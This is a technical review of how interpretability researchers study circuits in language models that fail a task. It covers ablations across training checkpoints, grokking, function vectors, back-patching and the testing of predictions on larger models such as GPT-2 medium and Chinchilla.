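In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits through the training of Pythia, a family of open models with 154 checkpoints each. They limited the floor problem by choosing four tasks that were "simple and feasible for even the smaller models". These were indirect object identification, choosing "he" or "she" to match a name, completing a range of years with a later year, and making a verb agree with its subject. They measured performance with differences in logits or probabilities instead of accuracy.

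The early checkpoints still did badly, and Tigges and colleagues warn that circuits found there are "generally not meaningful". Their definition of a circuit, the smallest set of connections that recovers at least 80% of the full model's performance, helps explain why. If the full model has a logit difference of 3, a circuit has to reach 2.4, which is hard to do by accident, but if the difference is 0.05, a circuit only needs 0.04, which connections unrelated to the task could easily produce.

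Tigges and colleagues left the smallest model, Pythia-70m, out of their detailed study of the indirect object circuit because it never learns the task. In the other models, they tested whether the algorithm stays the same only after all the expected types of attention head had appeared. Their finding that the algorithm is stable therefore applies to models that can already do the task.

Tigges and colleagues also tried to determine when individual heads appeared. Name mover heads emerged after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, during or just before the models became able to do the task. A researcher can recognise a name mover by what it attends to and copies, even when the model answers incorrectly. However, the team summed the scores for this behaviour only over the heads in each checkpoint's circuit. If early circuits are not meaningful, they may omit a name mover that already exists,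 and the method would then date it too late.

Li and Subramani had more difficulty with OLMo-2-1B, another open model with public checkpoints, because they kept all six tasks they had used for finished models. They examined eight checkpoints from the main phase of training, which covers about 4 trillion tokens, and two from short final phases on curated data. Accuracy on addition, science questions and multiple-choice colour questions stayed near chance for most of the main phase. They found necessity hard to interpret there because an ablation had little performance to reduce. They left the value blank wherever the baseline was zero.

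Accuracy then jumped in the final phases, from 2% to 37% on addition, from 27% to 60% on the easier science questions and from 38% to 98% on the colour questions. Accuracy now had room to fall under ablation, but the random control became a problem because OLMo-2-1B has only 272 attention heads and MLP blocks, and removing even a handful at random does a lot of harm. On the colour questions, where accuracy before ablation was between 93% and 98%, ablating the largest circuits lowered it to about 29%, while ablating equally large random sets lowered it to between 38% and 63%. For smaller circuits, the random sets did just as much damage as the circuits.

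A low necessity score can have different causes at different points in training. At an early checkpoint, the model may perform so poorly that the ablation cannot lower its score. At a late one, the control may reduce performance almost as much as the ablation under study. A graph of necessity over time would show low values in both cases, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the circuit never mattered.

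The timeline was clearest for indirect object identification. The largest circuit had a necessity of 0.5 to 0.7 from 9 billion tokens until the end of the main training phase, and this fell to 0.09 to 0.13 after the final phases.

One of Li and Subramani's measures can be computed at every checkpoint, whatever the model's accuracy. They find a separate circuit for each prompt and measure the share of it made up of components that recur in at least 95% of prompts. This share was highest in the first 32 billion tokens of training, at 44% to 67% depending on the task, and declined afterwards. They conclude that consistency emerges early, but it is less clear what is consistent, because the model couldn't yet do most of the tasks reliably. They choose components by their estimated effect on the log-probability of the right answer, so the recurring ones may have been general-purpose.

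### A mechanism that formed before the test score rose

In one well-understood case, researchers found a working mechanism while the test score was still poor. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Their clock had 113 hours, numbered 0 to 112, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37.

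Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer model on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon got all the training pairs right, but did badly on the test pairs for thousands of epochs (passes through the training data). After around 10,000 epochs, test accuracy rose steeply to nearly 100%. This delayed jump from memorising to generalising is called grokking.

By studying the weights of the finished model, Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm it had learned:

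1. The model represents each number as an angle on a circle. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, which the model stores as a sine and a cosine.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine the sines and cosines of the two inputs, using the standard trigonometric identities, to get the sine and cosine of the angle for a + b.
3. For each possible answer c, the model computes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113). This equals 1 when c is the right answer and is smaller for every other c.

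A single frequency isn't enough for a confident answer. With k = 14, an answer off by 8 still gets a cosine of 0.998. The model used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the results. If all five have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the answer off by 8 scores about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues checked this explanation with ablations on the fully trained model. They used a Fourier transform to split the logits into frequencies, and found that removing any one of the five key frequencies greatly increased the loss. Removing everything except the key frequencies reduced the loss by 70%.

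They then ran two versions of this ablation on checkpoints from throughout training. *Restricted loss* is the model's loss when only the key frequencies remain in its logits, which tests whether the mechanism is sufficient. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies, which tests whether it is necessary. A memorised solution is spread over many frequencies and should still work without these five, but a model that relies on the trigonometric algorithm should not.

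| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | stays high | stays high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | stays high | begins to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

In the middle phase, the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat even though the model was switching from its memorised answers to the algorithm. The switch was visible when the key frequencies were removed, which did more and more damage to performance on the training pairs as the phase went on. Performance on the test pairs improved only in the last phase, when weight decay, a training rule that penalises large weights, removed what was left of the memorised solution.

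### Why the method worked on modular addition

The excluded loss avoids the floor because Nanda and colleagues measured it on the training pairs, which the model got right. The model was failing on the test pairs, so an ablation there would have had all the problems described above. The same mechanism was at work on both sets, so they could test it on the training pairs, where performance could drop. This approach won't work for a language model that fails a task on every available prompt.

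The restricted loss doesn't require high accuracy. It measures how well the model does after the memorised solution, which interferes with the algorithm on pairs the model hasn't seen, is deleted. But a researcher has to know which frequencies to keep. Nanda and colleagues identified the five frequencies in the finished model, then applied them to earlier checkpoints. A researcher who had only the model at epoch 5,000, before the test score had moved, would not have known which ones to keep.

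Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures apply only to small networks on one task. They also note that the measures changed fairly smoothly before the jump but offered no way to predict when it would come.

### From modular addition to language models

Later work has found a similar order of events in language models, though without a complete algorithm to test. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites fact-recall circuits that form before a model learns the facts, and attention patterns that follow sentence structure before grammatical ability appears. It also points out that nearly all such evidence is retrospective. As with modular addition, researchers start from the finished mechanism and trace it back through saved checkpoints. Predictions remain rare, apart from work on which training texts a model will memorise.

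*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports the closest equivalent for a model that never rises above the floor. The task requires a model to learn labels from examples in its prompt. The experiment measures three abilities separately at checkpoints of OLMo-2: copying a label that has appeared more than once, withholding a label when each has appeared only once, and looking up the right label by its class in that same situation.

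The 1-billion-parameter model never managed the lookup, and the right label trailed by 0.5 to 3.5 on those prompts at every checkpoint. The other two abilities still appeared in a clear order. The model could copy repeated labels from the first checkpoint, but it learned to withhold labels only between 315 and 839 billion tokens, when the share of prompts on which it wrongly gave one fell from at least 60% to 17% or less. These percentages are rough because each condition had only thirty prompts, but the change is large. In addition to the other two abilities, a 7-billion-parameter version learned the lookup, reaching 67% accuracy on it by 630 billion tokens.

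At the small model's first checkpoint, the repeated label led by a margin of only 0.11. When the researchers knocked out sixteen heads that detect repeated tokens, the margin fell to −1.96, so the narrow lead came from large opposing effects that nearly cancelled.

This approach requires finding some part of the task the model can already do. The same study tested Pythia-1.4B at six checkpoints, found it at chance at every one, and concluded that the result "tells us nothing about the order".

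Accuracy can also be low because of how researchers combine answers. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026), a model gets credit for subject-verb agreement only if it predicts both the singular and the plural verb correctly. A model that always chose the singular would be right half the time on individual sentences and still score zero. Every Pythia model in the study scored below 2% during the first 512 training steps. By step 2,000, the median accuracy of ten 410-million-parameter models was 96.9%. The circuit kept shrinking long after that, so accuracy was uninformative about the mechanism near the ceiling as well as near the floor.

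Tracing a finished circuit backwards assumes that its parts did the same job earlier in training, and this can be wrong. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a period of training when Pythia-160M's score on indirect object identification drops below chance and later recovers, even though its general ability to predict text keeps improving. While its score is below chance, the model tends to prefer the repeated name. The study also finds causal effects that reverse between early and late training, in Pythia models of other sizes as well as in GPT-2 and OLMo. A measure that assumed the late effects would give misleading results for early checkpoints. Transplanting mature parameters into the low-scoring model moved its behaviour part of the way towards that of the mature model.

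## Experiments that raise a failing model's performance

A model that answers only 5% of a task's prompts correctly can still gain up to 95 percentage points. Some researchers therefore use rescue interventions, which change a failing model's activations to try to make it succeed. A large rise from near zero is easy to measure and estimates the probability of sufficiency, but it is harder to interpret because an intervention can raise the score for reasons unrelated to how the model normally does the task.

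### Supplying the task without the examples

A model can fail a task because the prompt doesn't specify it. If the prompt is only the word "old", nothing indicates that the model should output "young", but after ten examples of words paired with their opposites, it often does. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry information about the task from the examples to the point where the model answers.

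1. They ran the model on prompts with worked examples, kept those where it ranked the right answer first, and averaged each head's output at the last token.
2. They scrambled the examples so that each word had a random answer, then replaced one head's output with its average from step 1. The head's effect is the resulting rise in the right answer's probability.
3. They selected the heads with the largest average effect across tasks (10 of the 448 in GPT-J) and added together those heads' average outputs for one task. They call the sum a *function vector*.
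4. They added this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model, on a new prompt.

The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capital cities and translation into French.

| Model | No examples | With the vector | Scrambled examples | With the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
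| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

For GPT-J without examples, the probability of sufficiency is (57.5 − 5.5) / (100 − 5.5), or 0.55, if the vector never makes a right answer wrong. Todd and colleagues tested only queries that the model answers correctly after ten examples, although they report similar results when the other queries are included. These models were therefore at the floor because of the prompt, and already had the ability that the vector brought out.

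*Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (2025) extracts similar vectors from written instructions instead of examples. In the best models, these vectors raise accuracy on prompts without examples from below 20% to above 50%.

Todd and colleagues measured the effects of single heads on scrambled prompts, where GPT-J already got 39% right. In *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) measured these effects on prompts without any examples. They replaced one head's output at a time in GPT-J and Qwen3-4B and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose.

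One task was to find the negating word in a sentence, such as "not" in "I do not call customer service often", and another was to identify the words it negates. Vectors raised accuracy on the first task to about 90% in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen3-4B, but accuracy on the second stayed between 0% and 50%, depending on the output format.

Yanaka and Yamamoto left out one format of the second task because both models scored 0.0% on it even with ten examples. Raising a model's performance by copying in activations normally requires a prompt on which the model succeeds, because that prompt supplies the activations.

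Todd and colleagues combined vectors from simpler tasks to raise GPT-J's accuracy on a task it often failed, naming the capital of the last country in a list. They took the vector for copying the last item, added the vector for naming the first country's capital, and subtracted the vector for copying the first item. The combined vector gave 60% accuracy, compared with 32% after ten examples of the full task. But the same method scored only 7% on naming the opposite of the last word in a list, where ten examples gave 25%.

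### Whether the patch contains the answer

A patch that rescues performance reveals little if it simply supplies the output. One fixed vector can't do this for antonyms, because every query has a different answer, but it could for negating words. According to Yanaka and Yamamoto, always answering "not" would be right 64.7% of the time, slightly more often than either model was with ten examples (62.0% and 64.3%). They then tested the vectors only on sentences that the model had got right, where "not" may be the correct answer even more often. Much of the vectors' 80% to 90% accuracy could therefore come from making "not" more likely.

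Another experiment replaced the whole residual stream at the last token with its value from a prompt with examples. On this task the replacement had a large effect in late layers, where the copied state may already contain the word that the model was about to produce for the prompt with examples. Scoring only sentences that use "no" or "n't" would better test whether the model is finding the word.

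Todd and colleagues tested more directly whether the inserted vectors supplied answers. They converted each function vector into a probability distribution over the vocabulary. For capital cities, the top five words were "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", so the vector did contain possible answers. They then inserted a substitute vector built to match the distribution over the top 100 words. Accuracy on capitals was 58.1% with the substitute and 83.2% with the original; on antonyms, it was 4.8% and 48.2%. A list of likely answers could therefore account for much of the improvement on capitals but very little on antonyms.

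Function vectors worked when inserted in early and middle layers, but their effect fell sharply in late ones. If the vectors only promoted answer words, inserting them late should work about as well, so later layers probably perform part of the task.

### A filter trained on the right answers

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanism of Task-Oriented Information Removal in In-Context Learning*, tried to improve models' performance by removing information from their hidden states. They argue that without examples in the prompt, a hidden state contains information relevant to many possible tasks, so the output is plausible but arbitrary. After "Donald Trump, label:", a model may output "President" when the researcher wanted "Male". When the answer could be any token in the vocabulary, Llama 3.2-1B averaged 0.98% accuracy on six text classification datasets without examples and 71% with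 eight.

Their filter has two matrices. The first compresses the 2,048 numbers in the residual stream at the last token to a much smaller set, and the second expands them back to 2,048. Cho and colleagues froze the model and trained only these matrices, using 2,048 labelled prompts that contained no examples. They also stopped the last token from attending to earlier tokens in later layers, so the model couldn't recover what the filter had removed.

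Llama 3.2-1B initially classified the sentiment of film reviews with 4.49% accuracy, and even a filter that kept at most two dimensions raised this substantially. Cho and colleagues then retrained the filter to answer "A" or "B" instead of "positive" or "negative", and accuracy reached 88%. It was 84% when they retrained only the filter's second matrix and 0% when they retrained only the first.

These results suggest that the second matrix learned from the labels to write the answer word. The filter may therefore be close to an ordinary classifier inserted into the network, with one matrix detecting the sentiment and the other outputting the label. If so, the gain in performance shows that the sentiment can be read from the hidden state, but not that unwanted information was preventing the model from answering. Training a plain classifier on the same hidden states would show how much of the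 gain depends on the rest of the model.

The filter failed on capital cities, where no version had a lower loss than the untouched model. Cho and colleagues explain that each country has a different capital, so the model can't discard information about the country. The classifier explanation predicts the same failure, because a small linear map can choose between two labels much more easily than it can store a list of capitals. Function vectors got GPT-J to 83.2% on capitals, so the failure is specific to this intervention.

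### Rerunning a failed question through earlier layers

Both of these methods bring in information from outside the failed run, but in *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) used only activations from that run. They gave six models two-step questions, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They selected questions where the model could name the performer (John Lennon) and, separately, Lennon's spouse (Yoko Ono), but got the combined question wrong. Each model therefore had zero accuracy on its selected set of 202 to 595 questions.

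Biran and colleagues suspected that the model fails when it completes the first step too late. It usually identifies John Lennon in its early layers and then has to look up his spouse in later ones. If it identifies him late, the remaining layers may not store the fact about his spouse. *Back-patching* copies the state from a later layer into an earlier one, at the same position in the same prompt, and continues the computation from there. This gives the model another pass through the layers in between. Depending on the model and the position, back-patching corrected 32% to 66% of the failed questions.

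That figure is generous because a question counts as corrected if any pair of layers works. A 32-layer model has 496 pairs. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the right answer by accident, independently of the others, at least one would succeed on 39% of questions. Neighbouring pairs probably give similar results, so the true rate of accidental success could be much lower, but it is unlikely to be zero. In the experiment by Dawes and colleagues, removing random directions corrected 11 of 49 wrong answers in a single attempt.

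Choosing one pair of layers using half of the questions and testing it on the other half would give a fairer estimate. Biran and colleagues acknowledge that back-patching isn't yet a practical way to answer questions, because nobody knows in advance which pair will work.

The successful pairs fit the timing explanation. At the last token in LLaMA 2 13B, patches worked best when they moved a state from an upper layer to a lower one. *Patchscopes* (2024) reports a similar pattern for two-step questions in Vicuna 13B, where patches into layers 6 to 16 worked best. However, only 46 of the 1,104 candidate questions met its requirement that the model get both steps right.

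Other evidence is mixed. In four of the six models, the intermediate answer became readable at a later layer on failed questions than on successful ones. But in Pythia 6.9B, which had the highest correction rate, it became readable slightly earlier on failed questions (layer 4.9 on average, compared with 5.4).

Liu, Liu and colleagues offer another explanation in *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026). They tested GPT-J and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four steps. In Llama, on four-step questions, the final answer became readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, before the first intermediate answer became readable at the subject of the question (layer 5.6). This order is hard to explain if the model completes one step at a time.

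Liu and colleagues attribute failures partly to weak recall of later facts in the early layers, and argue that back-patching restores this recall. Back-patching should work under both their explanation and the timing explanation, so its success isn't evidence for one over the other. Liu and colleagues found no such reversal on two-step questions, the only kind that Biran and colleagues tested, so the timing explanation may still be right for those questions.

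### Failed instructions

Researchers can also patch a failed run with activations from a different version of the prompt. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct questions with an obvious one-word answer and told it not to use that word. On 624 of 2,500 prompts, the model's most probable answer contained the forbidden word.

Rana ran each prompt with and without the instruction forbidding a word, then copied the residual stream at the answer position from the unrestricted run into the restricted one, one layer at a time. In 125 failures, this lowered the forbidden word's probability by up to 0.15 on average. In 125 successes, it raised the probability by up to 0.38. Patching any of the first 18 layers had almost no effect. Rana concludes that the late layers carry the instruction's effect, and that in some failures naming the word had made it more likely.

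A patch after the last layer replaces the whole output with the unrestricted run's output, so it only repeats the comparison between the two prompts. The patches at layers 20 to 25 are more informative because later layers still process the patched state. These patches lowered the forbidden word's probability in failures by 0.05 to 0.15.

Even so, the patch wouldn't fix most failures. Rana sampled evenly across levels of the word's unrestricted probability, so only a fifth of the patched failures had an unrestricted probability of at least 0.8, compared with 70% of failures in the full set. The prohibition had lowered the word's probability in these high-probability failures by 0.19 on average, so restoring the unrestricted state would tend to make them worse. The prohibition had raised the probability in only 27% of all failures.

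### Testing an algorithm on wrong answers

In *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), Wu, Geiger and colleagues looked for the parts of an algorithm in a model's wrong answers. They asked Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model, to say "yes" only if a price fell within a given range, such as 1.30 to 8.55 dollars. Alpaca made too many errors on very narrow and very wide ranges, so they excluded those, and it was right 85% of the time on the rest. They hypothesised that Alpaca checks the lower limit, checks the upper limit, and then combines the results.

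Boundless DAS (distributed alignment search) learns which directions in the model's activations might hold the result of each check. The test, like the one in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, copies those activations between prompts and compares the output with the algorithm's prediction. The share of matches, called interchange intervention accuracy, was 0.86 at the best layer and position. On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca had answered wrongly, it was 0.71. Across layers and positions, the scores on these prompts had a correlation of 0.84 with those from the main experiment, which suggests that Alpaca processes both kinds of prompt in a similar way.

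Wu and colleagues had expected only partial support, because the hypothesised algorithm always gives the right answer and Alpaca doesn't. Suppose the price is 3.50 dollars, inside the range, but Alpaca answers "no". The researchers copy in the results of both checks from another prompt where the price is also inside the range, so the algorithm still predicts "yes". If Alpaca performs both checks correctly but makes its mistake afterwards, it will still answer "no", which the test counts as a mismatch. The score could reach 1 if the algorithm also predicted Alpaca's errors.

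The right baseline for 0.71 is the score of an intervention that does nothing. Wu and colleagues instead point out that 0.71 is far above Alpaca's accuracy on these prompts, which is zero. When the copied values should reverse the right answer, the algorithm predicts the wrong answer Alpaca originally gave. Doing nothing would match the prediction in every such case, so it would score 0.5 if half of the swaps reverse the answer.

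Wu and colleagues' controls also make the 0.71 less impressive. Random directions scored 0.53 on ordinary prompts at a location where the learned directions scored 0.83. In an untrained model with the same architecture, the method reached 0.69 at some positions by finding directions that pushed the output towards "yes" or "no" whatever the price. That score fell to zero when they changed the prompts, while Alpaca's stayed high, at 0.94 for the price range used in training and 0.95 for a new one. The correlation of 0.84 is therefore better evidence of a shared mechanism than the 0.71.

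### Dormant pathways

A successful rescue shows that inserting a state is sufficient for right answers, but not that the intact model ever uses that state. Kousar and Zia cite work by Makelov and colleagues on one way a rescue can mislead, in which the patch changes behaviour by activating a *dormant pathway*, a route to the output that doesn't normally carry the information.

Suppose a state consists of two numbers. The first differs between prompts but doesn't affect later layers. The second affects the output but is always 0. The state is (0, 0) on a failed prompt and (2, 0) on a successful one. Copying the whole state into the failed run gives (2, 0), and the output correctly stays the same, because the only number that changed has no effect.

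Suppose the researcher copies only the part of the state that lies along the diagonal direction (1, 1). The difference between the two states is (2, 0), and its projection onto the diagonal is (1, 1), so the failed run's state becomes (1, 1). The second number now has a value it never takes in normal use, and the output changes. The researcher could conclude that the model uses the diagonal direction to do the task, when the patch has turned a difference that doesn't affect the output into one that does.

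This is a particular risk with learned directions, as in Boundless DAS and the trained filter, because training rewards any direction that changes the output as desired. Copying a whole state between prompts at the same layer and position avoids the problem in this example. Adding a function vector to an existing state, or back-patching a state to a different layer, can still create combinations that the model never produces by itself.

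### Controls for a rescue

Kousar and Zia used shuffled vectors as a control for ablation, and the same control would work for rescues. If accuracy still rises when a researcher inserts a function vector with its entries shuffled, the disturbance alone is enough to raise it. Kousar and Zia also tried reversing the signs of randomly chosen entries, which keeps large values in their usual places. They consider this a weaker control because it leaves about half of the entries unchanged.

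A shuffled vector may be unlike anything the network normally produces, and it can fail for that reason alone. Kousar and Zia therefore also replaced a block's output on one image with the same block's output on another, which is realistic but has the wrong content. The equivalent control for a function vector is a vector from an unrelated task. An example from Todd and colleagues suggests that their vectors are specific. With the French translation vector, GPT-J continues "The word 'daily' means" with "tous les jours", the French for "every day", instead of an English definition.

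Unrelated vectors are especially useful as controls when the model fails by answering in the wrong format. If a vector for capital cities also improved sentiment classification, it might only be encouraging one-word answers.

None of these controls shows that the intact model uses the same mechanism. To test this, researchers need to ablate the proposed components in a condition where the intact model succeeds. Cho and colleagues did this for their filter, using Llama 3.2-1B and prompts with eight examples. They ablated heads they identified as helping to concentrate the hidden state in the directions that the filter keeps. Average accuracy fell from 71.0% to 55.0%, but only to 67.3% when they ablated the same number of random heads in the same layers.

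They also tested prompts where none of the examples had the right label, so the model couldn't copy the answer. Ablating the selected heads reduced accuracy from 14.5% to 1.1%, while ablating random heads reduced it to 10.7%. But on two of the six datasets, the intact model was already at the floor, scoring below 0.5%. The clearest evidence comes from a dataset of film reviews, where the intact model scored 44.9%. Accuracy there fell to 1.3% with the selected heads ablated and to 28.0% with random heads ablated.

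## Testing predictions on larger models that can do the task

Researchers can also run the experiment on a larger model that can do the task. The larger model's score has room to fall, so ablation and patching work normally. But the result describes the larger model, and the original question may have been about the smaller one.

Researchers first find a mechanism in a small model, on a task it does well. They then think of a second task that would test their understanding of the mechanism, but the small model fails it. So they work out what the mechanism predicts for that task and test the prediction on a larger model. For example, Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that copy a name from earlier in the sentence. If these heads belong to a general mechanism for choosing from a list, the same mechanism should also pick out colours. GPT-2 small is bad at the colour task, so the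 test needs a larger model.

### Answering by letter in Chinchilla

Some studies use only the last part of this design and start with a model that can do the task. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested whether methods developed on small models would work on Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model. They compared it with two smaller models of the same family on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on subjects from high school biology to accounting. They scored each model by the letter of the right answer and, separately, by its text.

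| Model | Scored by letter | Scored by text |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 27% |
| 7B | 26% | 32% |
| 70B | 68% | 65% |

The 7B model does better than guessing only when scored by the text of the answers. This suggests it can identify some of the correct answers but can't match them to their letters.

To test this, Lieberum and colleagues wrote questions that need no knowledge. One asks which of the options "concent", "confir", "rout" and "cand" corresponds to "concent". Only the 70B model beat chance. The smaller models had an average loss of ln 4, or about 1.39 nats, which is what a model gets by giving each of the four letters a probability of 25%, so they had learned to answer with one of the letters but not to choose the correct one.

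A graded score would not have helped with these two models, because they had no preference for the right letter. The researchers therefore studied the circuit in the 70B model, using six MMLU topics on which it did particularly well.

Chinchilla 70B has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and an MLP block, or 5,200 components in all. Lieberum and colleagues calculated how much each component's output directly raises the right letter's logit above the average for the four letters. Forty-five components accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. They then copied the outputs of all 45 from one prompt into another with a different right answer, which recovered most of the model's usual accuracy on the first prompt's answer.

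Two kinds of attention head stood out. "Content gatherer" heads move information from the text of the correct option to the end of the prompt. "Correct letter" heads use this information to attend to the matching letter and copy it to the output.

Lieberum and colleagues also changed the answer labels. With random capital letters instead of A to D, patching the correct letter heads' attention still recovered a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, the floor effect returned. Chinchilla did badly, and these heads seemed to contribute nothing. We can't tell from that null result whether the heads would matter in a model that handles numbered options well. An informal look at the attention patterns was more useful, because it suggested that the heads barely attended to the numbers.

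The study does not explain why the 7B model fails. That model might lack content gatherers or correct letter heads, or it might have both but too weak to affect the answer. Researchers could look for these heads by their attention patterns, which they can measure regardless of the model's accuracy.

### Size or training data?

The ability to match answers to letters appeared only in the 70B Chinchilla model. Lieberum and colleagues think this is probably because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because the task is inherently hard for a neural network, so they warn against concluding that it requires a very large model.

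In a later benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, Qwen2.5 0.5B answered 100% of the simple multiple-choice questions correctly, although it is 140 times smaller than the largest Chinchilla. But the benchmark asks for a colour that the prompt has just stated, while the Chinchilla questions use word fragments such as "confir", which rarely appear by themselves in ordinary text. Qwen also did much worse when the options had random letters, so its skill depends partly on the familiar letters A to D. These results show that a small model can learn a form of letter matching, but they don't show that Qwen would have passed Chinchilla's test.

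Li and Subramani reported that OLMo-2-1B's accuracy on similar colour questions jumped late in training. This jump is better evidence about training data, because the model's size stayed the same.

A model's knowledge can also depend on more than its size. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) trained several models for *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* and scored them on MMLU by answer text. Their 360-million-parameter models scored 34% to 35%, slightly above Chinchilla 7B's 32%, although differences in scoring make the comparison rough. Their standard 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 40% and their 3-billion-parameter model 39%. The larger model was trained on 100 billion tokens, compared with 419 billion for the smaller, and on a different mix of data.

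Researchers should therefore choose a second model that does the task well enough for an intervention to lower its performance measurably, rather than choosing it for its size. A well-trained small model also takes much less compute to study. However, different training data may have taught the second model a different method, which adds another confound. Mueller and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 small may work in "qualitatively different" ways from larger models that saw more data.

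### From names to colours in GPT-2

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) give the clearest example of the three-step design in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They started from the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, where "inhibition heads" steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, and asked whether this is a general procedure for choosing among candidates.

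Their second task, Colored Objects, describes three objects and asks for the colour of one. A prompt might list a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then ask what colour the pencil is. Each prompt starts with one worked example. GPT-2 small did badly, so the researchers switched to GPT-2 medium, which is about three times as large.

Merullo and colleagues first checked that the original circuit exists in the larger model, GPT-2 medium. The model ranked the right name above the wrong one on all 1,000 indirect object prompts, and it used the same types of attention head. On Colored Objects it was right only 49.6% of the time, but it always named one of the three colours in the question, so choosing among them at random would score 33%.

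That 16-point gap was large enough for an ablation to show an effect. The researchers had identified three heads that seemed to carry information about which object the question asks about, and called them content gatherers after the heads in Chinchilla, a model about 200 times larger. Blocking these heads from attending to the question reduced accuracy to 35%, close to chance, while blocking three random heads from the same layers left it at 49.9%.

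Of the 32 heads that were among the most important 2% for either task, the two tasks shared 25 (78%). Two less similar tasks, completing a range of years and naming capital cities, shared only 17% to 25% of their components with these circuits. The researchers acknowledge that the exact overlap depends on their threshold for importance.

The main difference was in the three inhibition heads, which were active on the colour task but spread their signal over all three colours, including the right one. A negative mover head, which lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, was mostly inactive. Based on the indirect object circuit, the model should do better if these heads attended only to the wrong colours. Merullo and colleagues tested this by splitting each head's attention equally between the two wrong colours.

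| Intervention in GPT-2 medium | Accuracy on Colored Objects |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover head only | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads only | 81.5% |
| All four heads | 93.7% |

The full repair made no right answers wrong, so it corrected about 87% of the original errors, which is its probability of sufficiency. But these gains overstate what the model can do, because the researchers had to specify which colours were wrong. For the negative mover head, the improvement is close to automatic, because the head makes whatever it attends to less likely, so pointing it at the wrong answers makes the right one more likely.

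The inhibition heads provide a better test because they have little direct effect on the output, so they should work by changing where the mover heads attend. After the repair, the mover heads' attention to wrong colours fell by 8.7% on average, and their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. Both changes were predicted from the circuit in GPT-2 small. Merullo and colleagues measured them on the 496 prompts that the model originally got right, so the changes do not simply reflect a switch from wrong answers to right ones.

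The choice of task weakens the result somewhat. The researchers knew Colored Objects from earlier work and picked it because its solution looked similar to the indirect object circuit. Preliminary work on two other tasks had found almost no overlap. The study is good evidence that two similar tasks can share a mechanism, but not of how often this happens.

### Do mechanisms carry across sizes?

Any conclusion about the small model depends on how similar the two models are internally. Tigges and colleagues compared the circuits for indirect object identification in Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The expected heads generally accounted for more than 50% of the relevant effect at each step of the algorithm, and more than 70% at the step that produces the final answer. The circuits also had smaller differences. For example, duplicate-token heads appear in the larger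 models' circuits but not in that of the 160-million-parameter model.

This similarity may not extend to tasks that small models fail, which matter most here. Tigges and colleagues chose tasks that small models can do, and they consider it very possible that harder tasks, which allow a wider range of solutions, would show different trends. They also studied only one family of models, all trained on the same data.

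Even when the general algorithm is similar, individual heads may not correspond. Merullo and colleagues listed the ten most important heads for each of their two tasks in larger versions of GPT-2. Five heads appeared on both lists in GPT-2 Large and none did in GPT-2 XL, although many of the heads listed for XL still seemed to be mover heads. Larger models have more routes to the same answer, so a prediction should specify what a head does rather than its position.

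The same kind of head can also have opposite effects in different models. In GPT-2 small, negative mover heads lower the right name's logit, so they hurt performance. GPT-2 medium's negative mover head attends to the repeated name and lowers that name's logit instead, which makes it the most important head for the right answer. A researcher who had studied only GPT-2 small would predict that ablating negative movers improves performance, and would be wrong about GPT-2 medium even though the rest of the circuit matches.

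Differences between model families may matter more than size. In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models. In Pythia, every attention head has its own keys and values, the vectors that determine what it attends to and what it copies. Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values. Venkatesh counted how many heads had to be removed before a model lost 80% of its performance.

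| Model | Indirect objects | Repeated random tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | over 20 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 |

The type of attention predicts these counts much better than the number of parameters does. Attention design may not be the cause, though, because the two families also differ in training data, tokenizer and training recipe, as Venkatesh acknowledges. Sharing values between heads may also affect the count, because removing one shared set of values disables six or seven attention heads at once in these Qwen models.

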